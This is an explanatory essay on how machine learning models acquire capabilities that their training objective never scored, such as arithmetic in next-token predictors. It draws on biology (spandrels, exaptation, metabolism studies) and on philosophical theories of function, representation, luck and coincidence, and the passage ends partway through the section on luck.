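# Happy accidents in machine learning: how to describe capabilities the training objective never required

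## Objectives, capabilities and three senses of "required"

In machine learning, a happy accident is a useful capability that a system develops although nobody trained it for that purpose. The standard example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. It was trained to guess the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, but it could also add numbers, translate and unscramble words. Researchers have described such capabilities as emergent, as unexpected, or as side effects. These labels imply different things about where a capability came from, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of what training does and what it rewards.

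### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to improve one quantity, the objective, which is called a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. The usual method is gradient descent. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates the loss, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with the next batch. Each update depends only on the current weights, the examples and the loss, so no step refers to a capability.

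A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2, about 10 bits when p is 1/1,000, and 0 when p is 1. The objective is the average loss over the whole corpus, which may contain trillions of words. Pretraining produces a base model, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as good at continuing text and unreliable at following instructions.

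Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a much smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, as *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) explains, or from an automatic check of the answer to a maths problem. The objective therefore changes between stages, and the next stage may train directly for a capability that the previous one never scored.

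The training objective shaped a model's weights, but it does not describe what those weights now compute. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. That inference also leaves out the later stages of training.

### Having a capability and showing it

A capability is something a system can reliably do under some input or prompt, whether or not anyone has yet asked for it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success, which excludes lucky guesses. But a high success rate can also mislead. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asking for 23 + 34. The model's answer would be correct, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model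 can add.

Their own proposal is that a model has a capability if, under at least some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. Their shorthand is that the model would succeed if it "tried", though they don't mean anything mental by the word. Their practical test is to vary the question. If the original question is "23 + 34", changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording it as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not.

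GPT-3's arithmetic does fairly well by this standard. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports that it got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones when the prompt included some solved examples. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit test sums, so memorization of those exact sums explains very little. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which looks like an error in calculation rather than a missing memorized answer.

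The other half of the definition, "under some input or prompt", separates having a capability from showing it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer of a publicly available model. Its score on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to the weights. Someone who had tested the model only with plain questions would have concluded that it lacked the capability.

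Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, used an even smaller intervention. They made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every response with the same two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then the word "Okay". Accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the same model further trained with reinforcement learning. Two such tokens cannot teach the model mathematics, so the capability must already have been in the weights. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and forcing the opening recovered much of what reinforcement learning had appeared to add.

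The same researchers traced the cue to the data for a late stage of Olmo's training, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. They replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained. Responses that began with "Chicken" then scored 37.2%, against 2.4% without the edit. So the link between cue and reasoning depends on what the corpus happened to contain. Training also rewarded the reasoning itself, since the corpus held worked solutions and the loss scored the model on every token of them, so a capability revealed by an odd prompt may have been trained in the ordinary way.

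*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls capabilities of this kind "latent", meaning that prompting or steering can bring them out, and calls those that would take further training "absent". This distinction is less clear when the prompt is long. GPT-3 restored words with stray characters between their letters about 8% of the time with no examples in the prompt, and about 67% of the time with 100 examples. The prompt supplied part of the skill, and training had supplied in-context learning, the capability to pick up a task from examples without any change to the weights.

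### What an objective can require

People who disagree about whether training "required" a capability are often using the word in different senses.

In the plainest sense, a capability is required when the objective scores it directly. When Wang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on maths problems, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, so the objective required solving those problems. Writing out the working was not required in this sense, because it helped the model earn the reward but was not itself scored.

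A capability may also be implied, meaning that every system scoring well enough on the objective must have it, even though the objective never mentions it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, gives a short argument of this type. A translation exercise can be written as a single string: an instruction, an English text and a French text. Predicting the whole string includes predicting the French part, so the best possible predictor of the string is also the best possible translator for that exercise. The paper acknowledges that this is something of a toy setting, and that the practical problem is whether training ever gets close to the best possible predictor. Calling a capability implied therefore means little without specifying what score counts as "well enough".

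In the weakest sense, the capability improves the score a little, but systems can do respectably without it. Training favours such an instrumental capability indirectly. Radford and colleagues make this kind of claim when they turn from the toy setting to ordinary web pages. They say that a large enough model will begin to learn the tasks that people demonstrate in text "in order to better predict them". For example, their corpus contained stray sentences in which a writer quotes some French and then gives the English, and a model that can translate has an advantage in predicting the English. Instrumental capabilities also arise outside language. Nolfi mentions groups of robots that researchers selected only for their success at foraging, and that developed a way of communicating because it helped them forage.

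The remaining capabilities make no difference to the score. They might be by-products of some other trait, or appear by chance in one training run and not the next. Convincing examples are hard to find. GPT-3's ability to unscramble words is a candidate, since its developers thought such artificial puzzles were unlikely to occur in the training text, though they could not confirm it. But ordinary text is full of typing errors and oddly spaced words, and a model that can work out the intended words will predict slightly better. Nolfi holds that any improvement in a language model's skills lowers its prediction error, which would leave this category empty. That seems too strong, because a skill that never applies to the training text cannot change the loss on that text.

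The literature's vocabulary is loose on this point. Millière and Buckner report the view that mathematics and translation can arise as "byproducts" of next-token prediction, and Nolfi writes of side effects. Most of the capabilities they describe lower the loss and are instrumental in the sense just defined.

### The addition example

Suppose that one in every 10,000 tokens in a corpus is the answer to a sum, and that 200 answers are equally likely. A model that cannot add can still learn which tokens tend to follow an equals sign, but it can do no better than give each of the 200 answers a probability of 1/200. Its loss on that token is then log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, while a model that adds perfectly has a loss of zero. Averaged over the corpus, learning to add reduces the loss by 7.6 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0008 bits per token.

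Nobody asked for addition, and the training code contains no mention of it. Training rewards it all the same, faintly.

Whether addition is also implied depends on how good a score the model must reach. A model that cannot add will still beat one that can if it is 0.001 bits per token better at placing commas, so at ordinary levels of loss addition is only instrumental. Such trade-offs are not possible close to the optimum. If a model is within 0.0001 bits per token of the lowest attainable loss, its loss on the average sum can be at most 1 bit above the minimum, because a larger excess on the sums alone would exceed the whole margin. The model must therefore be fairly good at producing the answers, but it need not calculate them. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, and a big enough table of memorised sums would reduce the loss by the same amount.

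*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory from terms like this one. It assumes that prediction breaks down into many separate skills. If a skill matters for a fraction p of the text, and learning it cuts the loss there from b to a, it lowers the average loss by p(b − a). In the addition example, p = 1/10,000, b = 7.6 and a = 0. Models should learn the most useful skills first, and larger models should learn more of them.

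The theory simplifies how models learn. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that it typically treats skills as independent contributions, when many build on others. For example, learning addition doesn't help a model that cannot yet read digits, and it helps more if the model can also follow a word problem. Michaud and colleagues themselves found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting most tokens uses several skills.

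The reward for learning addition looks small when averaged over all tokens, but it adds up over training. The open models that Michaud and colleagues examined had trained on about 300 billion tokens. If one token in 10,000 begins a sum, that is 30 million sums, and a model that never learned to add would incur about 230 million bits of extra loss. In their theory, a model learns a skill only if the number of relevant examples passes some threshold. In an experiment with 500 artificial subtasks of unequal frequency, they found a rough amount of data below which networks failed to learn a given subtask. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples have to be distinct, since repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills. Neither work gives the threshold for addition in ordinary prose.

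Whether a model can learn a skill in useful steps probably matters as much as how far the complete skill would lower the loss. If the 200 answers are the numbers from 0 to 199, a model that learns to get only the last digit right has cut the possibilities from 200 to 20 and saved 3.3 of the 7.6 bits. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so a skill that lowers the loss at each step should be easier to reach than one that lowers it only when complete. Memorising common sums also lowers the loss early, which may delay the general method or make it unnecessary. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy on arithmetic was closely tied to how often the inputs occurred in text corpora, which suggests that practice on particular numbers helped.

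Sceptics had reason to doubt that a model would learn much from very small reductions in loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern prompted by GPT-3, estimates that guessing "he" or "she" at random adds under 0.02 bits per character to the loss. Errors such as calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The essay argues that these last fractions of a bit hold most of what we think of as intelligence. It also concedes that the argument could have failed if the world had contained too little text to separate the signal from the noise, or if models had used all their capacity on surface facts. A LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, goes further and imagines that the abilities people care about reduce the loss too little to distinguish from sampling error.

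Pretraining has proved sufficient for simple addition, at least. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four base models with no instruction tuning and no special training in arithmetic, and they scored between 98.5% and 100%. The scores don't show how many sums the models' training data contained, or how few would have been enough. Even less is known about subtler skills, and no formula yet relates a skill's frequency in the data to when a network acquires it.

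An engineer who had done the calculation beforehand would have known that the training objective rewarded addition, but not whether the model would learn it. The objective scores some capabilities explicitly. A model needs others to reach a good enough score, while some improve the score only a little and some may not improve it at all. Which of these should be called accidents?

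## Describing unrewarded capabilities with terms from biology and philosophy

Biologists have argued for decades over a similar question. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, but organisms also have traits that do neither, and some traits that are useful today first spread for a different reason. Many of the terms biologists and philosophers use for these cases also fit trained networks, and each implies a testable claim.

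### Adaptations, by-products and exaptations

An adaptation is a trait that spread because of something it does. Zebras' stripes, for example, seem to deter biting flies. They are an adaptation for deterring flies if striped zebras suffered fewer bites and therefore left more offspring than similar zebras without stripes. The counterpart in deep learning is an instrumental capability, such as translation in a model whose training text includes translated quotations. For translation to count as instrumental, a model that can translate must have a lower loss than a similar model that cannot.

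In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues treated almost every trait as an adaptation. They suggested that many traits are by-products, like the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Spandrels are the curved, roughly triangular surfaces between neighbouring arches that support a dome. The mosaics in St Mark's fit these surfaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them, but Gould and Lewontin argued that the spandrels exist only because a dome on round arches leaves gaps. The sound of a heartbeat is an uncontroversial example of a biological by-product, since pumping blood makes a noise that does nothing for the animal.

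A possible counterpart in deep learning is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recounts that the network developed an internal record of the board and could predict legal moves even for positions that no legal game can reach. Skill with those positions cannot have lowered the loss, because they never occur in the training games. The network gained it as a by-product of learning to predict moves in ordinary positions, which did lower the loss.

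One could object that predicting legal moves is a single capability, which training favoured in the ordinary way, and that the impossible positions are just new inputs. The number of by-products we find depends on how finely we divide capabilities, so anyone who calls a capability a by-product needs to specify which inputs they mean.

Adaptationists, biologists who look first for a trait's use, reply that selection did favour many supposed by-products. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this argument about the spandrels themselves in 1995. He argued that builders knew other ways to fill the corners under a dome, and that the builders of St Mark's probably chose smooth surfaces because they were good for mosaics. The same argument could be made about GPT-3's unscrambling of words. If training rewarded the skill because the text contained typing errors, then the skill was a hidden requirement.

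The opposite danger is that an imaginative person can think of a use for almost any trait. Researchers can settle such arguments more easily for networks than for animals, because they can search the training data, delete the suspected examples and train again, while they can't rerun the zebra's evolution without flies.

Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" in 1982 for a trait that arose in one role, or in none, and later took on another. Feathers probably served first as insulation and only later in flight. Wagner (2020) points out that exaptations differ in how much change they require. A forelimb needed extensive alteration to become a bat's wing. The proteins that bend light in the lens of the eye began as enzymes, and they took on the new role with little change beyond their genes becoming active in a new place. Some enzymes that protect bacteria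 from one antibiotic can already break down several others without any genetic change. Developers likewise put a network's capabilities to new uses by retraining it, or just by writing a different prompt.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) describes a clear case of a co-opted capability. In 2013 researchers trained a small network, Word2vec, to predict missing words. The network assigned each word a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings received similar lists. The lists arose because they helped predict missing words, but developers soon used them for machine translation, judging whether a text was favourable, and many other tasks.

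A co-opted capability must be older than its present use, but the term leaves open how the capability first arose. Feathers were already an adaptation when they came to be used for flight, while the spandrels, if Gould and Lewontin were right, were a by-product that artists later put to use. Developers often save copies of a network during training, so they can test whether an earlier copy already had the capability.

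### How often do unrequired abilities appear?

Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, used computer models of metabolism to measure how common by-products are, which a list of examples cannot show. In these models, a metabolism is a set of chemical reactions drawn from more than 5,000 known ones. It can live on a food source, such as glucose, if its reactions can turn that source into all 63 basic molecules that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to build itself.

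They began with the reactions of *E. coli* and changed them at random, one step at a time, accepting a change only if the metabolism could still live on glucose. After many steps, the set of reactions was random except for that requirement. They tested 500 such metabolisms on 49 other food sources. Of the 500, 96% could live on at least one other source, and on average they could live on 4.86, about a tenth of those tested, although the procedure had required only that they live on glucose.

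Barve and Wagner then repeated the exercise, requiring each of the other food sources in turn. Metabolisms that had to live on acetate could also live on an average of 9.75 other sources, while those that had to live on deoxyadenosine, a component of DNA, could live on an average of only 0.1 others. Metabolisms with more reactions tended to have more extra abilities. Two metabolisms that met the same requirement often differed in which extra foods they could use, much as two training runs with different random seeds may produce different capabilities. Researchers outside the project told Quanta Magazine (2013) that the study was a first step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes, at least within this system.

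Hosseini and Wagner (2016) followed up with a smaller system in which they could check every case. In *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, they examined all 2⁵¹ (about 10¹⁵) subsets of the 51 reactions at the core of *E. coli*'s metabolism on ten food sources. Every metabolism that could live on fructose could also live on glucose, so requiring a metabolism to live on fructose implies that it can live on glucose, in the same way that a good enough score can imply a capability. The reverse is false, since 5% of the metabolisms that could live on glucose could live on none of the other nine sources.

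Extra abilities might come from spare reactions. To test this, Hosseini and Wagner looked at minimal metabolisms, which would lose the required ability if they lost any single reaction. Of the 161 minimal metabolisms for glucose, 154 could also live on another carbon source, but only 16 of the 76 for acetate could. Spare reactions therefore account for some by-products, but metabolisms without spare reactions can have them too.

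These metabolisms are computer models, and Barve and Wagner assumed that every nutrient could get into the cell. Their percentages also don't apply to neural networks, because they sampled evenly from the metabolisms that met their requirement, whereas gradient descent has an inductive bias and reaches some low-loss networks far more often than others. But machine learning researchers could copy the design by setting a requirement, gathering many systems that meet it, and counting what else those systems can do.

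### Functions and useful accidents

Noses reliably hold up spectacles, which benefits many people, but that is not what noses are for. According to the selected-effects theory, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Noses helped their owners by warming and filtering air long before anyone wore spectacles.

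For a study of happy accidents, the theory's main attraction is that it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, even useful ones. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) emphasises two other advantages. A trait's function helps to explain why the trait exists, and a trait can malfunction by failing to perform its function, as a heart does in cardiac arrest. If the theory applies to networks, some of a language model's weights could have the function of adding numbers, and a wrong sum could be a malfunction. Othello-GPT's skill with impossible positions would have no function.

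Early versions of the theory covered only things that reproduce, which would exclude a network in training. In 2017 Garson proposed a broader version, which requires only that a trait outlasted its rivals because of something it did. Neurons do not reproduce, but some survive longer than others because of their connections. An infant who gets more attention with a piercing cry than with a quieter one will keep using the piercing cry, and on Garson's account the function of that cry is then to attract attention.

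Critics objected that this version implies that rocks have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks a rock malfunctions when it erodes. In response, Garson in 2024 tightened the requirement that the rivals belong to one population. He defines a population as individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing through their use of shared resources. Rocks that grind against each other are not a population because, unlike animals at a water hole, they don't affect one another by using a shared resource.

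Millikan had another way to explain how things that do not reproduce can have functions. Something has a derived function if a device with its own function produced it as a means of performing that function. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, has no ancestors, but it derives its function from the brain mechanism that shapes it, which evolved to produce useful connections.

On the rival causal-role view, which the philosopher Robert Cummins set out in 1975, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of the larger system, regardless of the part's history. If a network's addition depends on a group of weights to carry a 1, then carrying is their function, whether training favoured them or they arose by chance. This is often all a researcher needs to describe how a network works. But it cannot identify happy accidents, because an accidental part may contribute as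 much as any other. Garson adds that a notion of function without history leaves no room for malfunction, because on this view a crushed kneecap has simply stopped doing what it did before.

The selected-effects theory also has critics who accept that history matters. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, argue that the functions it identifies explain traits only in simple cases. If flies always prefer plain coats, then "stripes deter flies" does explain why zebras have stripes. But if flies evolve to specialise in whatever pattern is most common, stripes protect zebras only while striped coats are rare. The theory still assigns stripes the function of reducing bites, but leaves out the rarity that the explanation depends on.

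Their real example is the Gouldian finch. Aggressive red-headed birds win nest holes from black-headed ones but do badly against each other. The two types coexist at about one red to three black. Winning nest holes is the function of the aggression, but that does not explain why only a quarter of the birds have it.

Pretraining is closer to the simple version of the zebra story, because the text does not change in response to the network. The finch comparison fits better when a system learns by playing against copies of itself, because the opponent improves along with the player. Even in pretraining, a skill's value can depend on which other skills the network has already learned.

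Christie and colleagues point out that selection may favour a trait so weakly that it survives mainly by luck, and that some versions of the theory would still give it a function. Similarly, a capability such as addition could have a function and still exist largely by chance if it lowers a model's average loss by less than a thousandth of a bit.

### Does gradient descent count as selection?

Gradient descent calculates a change that should lower the loss, whereas natural selection works on random variation. Gradient descent also alters a single network and overwrites its old weights, so there is no population to select from, as there is in natural selection.

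*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* addresses the first difference. It treats training as a form of artificial selection in which weights that reduce prediction error persist. It acknowledges that the changes are directed but considers this irrelevant, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems reasonable, since a trait can persist because of its effects whether or not the variation was random.

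The lack of rivals is a bigger problem, at least for Garson's definition. A defender could look for a population of rivals inside the network. If two mechanisms help predict the same token and one comes to predict it well, little error remains to strengthen the other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a network that first memorised answers to modular addition problems (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), then learned a general method, and then lost the memorised answers. This looks like one mechanism outlasting another. But it is hard to say what counts as an individual when the same weights can belong to several mechanisms.

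Reinforcement learning fits Garson's account better. The probabilities of all the answers a model might give add up to 1, so when training makes one answer more probable, others become less probable. This resembles competition for a shared resource, and the whole process resembles the infant's discovery of the piercing cry.

The concept of a derived function can be applied without a population. Engineers build training procedures to produce networks with a low loss, so whatever a procedure produces as a means to a low loss could have a derived function. But the same procedure also produces by-products, and to exclude them we would have to determine whether the capability helped lower the loss.

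The philosopher Nicholas Shea addresses a similar question more directly by asking which processes stabilised a behaviour. He includes learning from feedback alongside natural selection, so his account doesn't require a population. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the behaviour in the past, and otherwise it is accidental. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this account to language models.

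Whether gradient descent is literally selection therefore depends on the definition of selection. Under each of these definitions, describing a particular capability requires much the same evidence about whether its effect on the loss helped to produce or preserve the weights behind it. Experiments can provide that evidence without settling what selection is.

### What exactly did training favour?

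Even if we know the full history, we can describe one effect in several ways. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, which are food. On Shea's account, the frog's task is therefore to catch food, and it fails if it catches a speck that isn't food.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* raises the same issue about a model that names Warsaw as the capital of Poland. If Poland moved its capital tomorrow, the answer would become false, but "Warsaw" would still be the most likely continuation given the model's training text. Pretraining favours the answer because it is likely, whether or not it is true. In fine-tuning on human ratings, however, raters who are asked to reward honesty mark down a false answer because it is false. The paper concludes that sensible and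 true answers from a model fine-tuned in this way are no longer "merely a fortunate side effect" of training. The same capability can therefore need a different description after fine-tuning than it did after pretraining.

Some philosophers who work with teleosemantics doubt that even fine-tuning connects a model's answers to the world. In this family of theories, what an internal state represents depends on its function, and therefore on its history. The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current models face serious challenges in meeting the requirement for a selection history. It claims that the internal states of pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that the selection history of language models is connected to the world only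 through human raters. He argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from the case of animals, which evolution selected for tasks such as feeding and fleeing.

Defenders have several replies. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that learning alone may supply the right kind of history, without selection. They also point out that people often connect to the world secondhand. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our statements about it are still about uranium. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* adds that representing the world may be a means to prediction, since a model with some grasp of physics will be better at predicting a physics textbook.

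The sceptics are right that raters can reward only what they believe, so fine-tuning would reinforce any error that all the raters shared. Their objection is weaker when an automatic check supplies the reward, as with many maths problems, because the reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, a thought experiment about a being physically identical to an ordinary person but without that person's past. Theories of representation that depend on history imply that none of Swampman's internal states represents anything, which many people find hard to accept. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce an exact copy of a trained model's weights, the copy would add as well as the original, although no training had favoured addition. We can therefore find out whether a network has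 a capability by testing it, although its history bears on why it has that capability. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes the compatible claim that understanding does not require internal states directed at the world.

### Nolfi's account of indirect acquisition

These theories classify capabilities after they have appeared. Nolfi tries to explain why next-token prediction produces so many of them. He argues that predicting the next word accurately requires understanding the text so far, which in turn requires cognitive skills. To predict what a character in a story will say, for example, a model has to work out the character's goals and keep track of which events the character knows about. Training therefore develops these skills indirectly. Similarly, a robotic hand trained to solve a Rubik's cube became skilled at turning and shifting objects.

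Nolfi expects that the more indirectly a skill is connected to the task, the less likely it is to develop, so he needs to explain why prediction works as well as it does. He gives three reasons. The first is that prediction error is a very informative measure of the model's skills, although skill with impossible Othello positions is an exception. The second is that written language is more predictable than a physical system such as a robot, in which small differences can quickly grow into large ones. The third is the huge amount of text available, though his conclusion repeats only the first two.

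His account also suggests why capabilities that nobody trained for are often usable. A skill helps prediction only as far as it works with the model's other skills. For instance, factual knowledge lowers the loss when the model can express it in words, so people can later retrieve it by asking ordinary questions.

According to Nolfi, developers can forecast a model's overall error from its size, data and computing budget, but they cannot infer from this which abilities a model of a given size will have. He is more confident about predicting the full range of abilities that language models could ever acquire. People shaped language with their own cognitive abilities, so those abilities should be enough to understand it, and he expects models trained on human text to acquire no others. They could still outperform any individual by combining what many people know. He contrasts them with AlphaZero,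 which learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies that were new to human players.

The argument for this limit has gaps. Even if human abilities are enough to understand text, training might find other methods that predict it just as well. Text also includes weather records and lists of protein sequences, and predicting these well could require abilities that the people who wrote them down never had. Even without these gaps, the limit would not apply to the many models that developers now train further by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error of the kind that Nolfi exempts.

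### The descriptions and their tests

A capability can fit more than one description. For example, it is both instrumental and lucky if training favours it but only some runs develop it. A capability of any origin can be co-opted, because co-option concerns later use. Whether a requirement is "hidden" depends partly on people, since it stops being hidden once someone notices it. The table gives the main claim behind each description and a finding that would count against it.

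| Description | What must be true | What would tell against it |
|---|---|---|
| Implied capability | Every system that scores well enough on the objective has it. | A system with an equally good score lacks it. |
| Instrumental capability (adaptation) | Nothing scores it by name, but it improved the score during training, and this helped to produce or preserve it. | It develops just as readily when nothing in the data or reward makes it useful. |
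| By-product (spandrel) | It comes with another trait or with the architecture, and makes no difference to the objective. | Removing it, and leaving everything else intact, makes the training score worse. |
| Co-opted capability (exaptation) | It arose in one use, or in none, before anyone put it to its present use. | Copies of the network saved before the new use lack it. |
| Lucky outcome | It appears in some training runs and not in others that are alike in everything the designers control. | It appears in almost every run, whatever the random seed. |
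| Hidden requirement | Something in the data or reward called for it, though nobody had noticed. | It still develops after researchers remove the suspected source and retrain. |

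## What it means to call a capability lucky

People who call a capability lucky may mean any of four things. The capability may have been improbable. It may have been fragile, so that a slightly different training run would not have produced it. It may have been a coincidence, a match between facts that have no shared explanation. Or it may have surprised people. Surprise depends on the observers, while the other three depend on how the training went. Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the others.

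Several of them apply to an experiment that Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They tested language models of five sizes, with ten models of each size that had started from different random weights. One test was whether a model that had read the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8 would predict 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights.

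### Improbable or fragile?

Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-luck epistemology and pragmatic encroachment*, defends the modal account of luck, on which an event is lucky if it happens but fails to happen in close possible worlds with similar starting conditions. A possible world is a way things could have gone, and it is close if little would have had to change. A lottery win is improbable, but on this account it is lucky because it is fragile, meaning that the winner would have lost if a few balls had fallen differently. This morning's sunrise was not lucky, because no small change would have stopped it. Luck comes in degrees, so someone whom a sniper's bullet misses by inches is luckier than someone it misses by a few feet.

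Engineers can try the close alternatives to a training run by keeping the architecture, data and objective the same, changing the seed or a few starting weights, and training again.

An outcome can be fragile without being improbable. A player who survives a round of Russian roulette had a five in six chance, but still seems lucky. *On luck and modality* uses this case against an earlier version of Pritchard's account, which required a lucky event to fail in at least half of the close worlds. Similarly, 95 seeds in 100 might produce a skill, with the failures so scattered among the successes that changing one starting weight could turn a success into a failure. If the data clearly reward the skill and the engineers know the success rate, a success is fragile but neither a coincidence nor a surprise.

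A capability can also be improbable but robust. For example, a skill might develop only if two parts of the network start out similar enough, which happens with one seed in 100. A run that starts well past that threshold will learn the skill even if someone changes the weights slightly or reorders the data. The same condition explains every success, and engineers who have trained 500 such models should expect about five to have learned the skill.

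Judging luck only by how close a different outcome was can also overstate it. A lottery loser was only a few balls away from winning, but *On luck and modality* points out that nobody would call this terrible bad luck, because losing was nearly certain. Similarly, a model that cannot play chess isn't especially unlucky just because one neighbouring seed would have produced a model that can.

A harder problem is deciding which conditions to hold fixed. In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, Sophie buries her treasure in the only patch of soil in the northwest of an island where roses can grow. A month later Vincent, who knows nothing about the treasure, digs it up while planting a rose bush in the same patch. If we hold the soil, the depth of the treasure and both people's tastes fixed, he was bound to find it. If we allow that Sophie might have dug a deeper hole, he could easily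 have missed it. *On luck and modality* argues that facts about possible worlds cannot determine which conditions to hold fixed, so the modal account is incomplete.

The same problem arises with the "Okay" cue that improved Olmo-3-7B's reasoning. The cue was no accident given the model's training data, but the developers could easily have used worked solutions that opened with another word. Researchers who vary only the seed, and hold fixed everything the designers control, are following a convention. Other people can repeat the test, but it leaves out any luck in the choice of data.

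### Coincidence and surprise

Owens (1992), in *Causes and Coincidences*, analyses a coincidence as an event whose parts have independent causes. Crane (1996), in a review of the book, illustrates the idea with a story from Aristotle. A man eats spicy food, goes to a well for a drink, and meets robbers who kill him. We can explain why he went to the well and why the robbers went, but nothing explains why they were there at the same time. If a robber had given him the spicy food to lure him there, their meeting would not have been a coincidence.

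Later philosophers found this definition too narrow. Lando (2017), in *Coincidence and Common Cause*, argues that the parts of a coincidence may share a cause. In her main example, a boy throws a ball that bounces from one balcony to another and strikes the high A on a piano on each. His throw caused both notes, but the match between them is still a coincidence. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, doubts this example because hitting the first piano helped cause the second note, and offers a cleaner one in which a single switch sets off two random draws. The first draw is from the first of 100 urns, each holding balls numbered 1 to 100, and the second is from the urn whose number is on the first ball. Both balls turn out to be number 4. The switch caused both draws, but the match is still a coincidence.

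A random seed is a common cause of every chance outcome in a training run, so sharing a seed doesn't show that two skills are otherwise related.

A coincidence can be entirely predictable. Suppose a model learns chess and Welsh by the same checkpoint because the corpus happens to contain enough of each. This happens with every random seed, and the engineers expect it because they have seen it in earlier runs. The shared timing is still a coincidence, because the only explanation is two separate ones put together, one about the chess in the corpus and one about the Welsh.

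Surprise depends on what people expected. Pritchard observes that a winning lottery ticket with the numbers 1-2-3-4-5-6 feels luckier than one with scattered numbers, although the two wins are equally lucky. De Rizzo leaves surprise out of the definition of coincidence because surprise varies with background knowledge. A base model's ability to add may surprise engineers who never counted the sums in its corpus. If the corpus contained millions of sums and the model learns to add with every random seed, the ability was practically inevitable, and one explanation covers all the runs.

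### The grain of the description

Bhogal, in *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, traces the trouble with coincidences to a difference between two descriptions of the same event. In the piano case, the detailed description is that the ball struck the high A on both pianos, and the looser one is that it struck the same note on both. The ball's exact path explains the detailed description well but explains the match badly, because the ball could have taken a different path and still struck matching notes, such as two low Gs.

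Bhogal contrasts this with a finding by the eighteenth-century doctor John Arbuthnot that London had recorded more male than female births in each of the previous 82 years. A causal history of every birth would explain the exact totals, but would make the pattern look like an enormous coincidence. A better explanation is that evolution tends to produce equal numbers of each sex at maturity, and because more boys than girls die in infancy, it favors more male births. This explanation would still apply if the yearly totals had been different.

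Bhogal judges explanations by their precision and robustness. An explanation is precise if the facts it cites bring about the outcome in most of the situations where those facts hold. It is robust if those same facts explain the outcome in most of the situations where the outcome occurs. A complete record of one training run, with its starting weights and every update, explains very precisely why that model learned to continue a repeated sequence. But it doesn't explain why all ten of the largest models learned to do so, because the other nine have different records.

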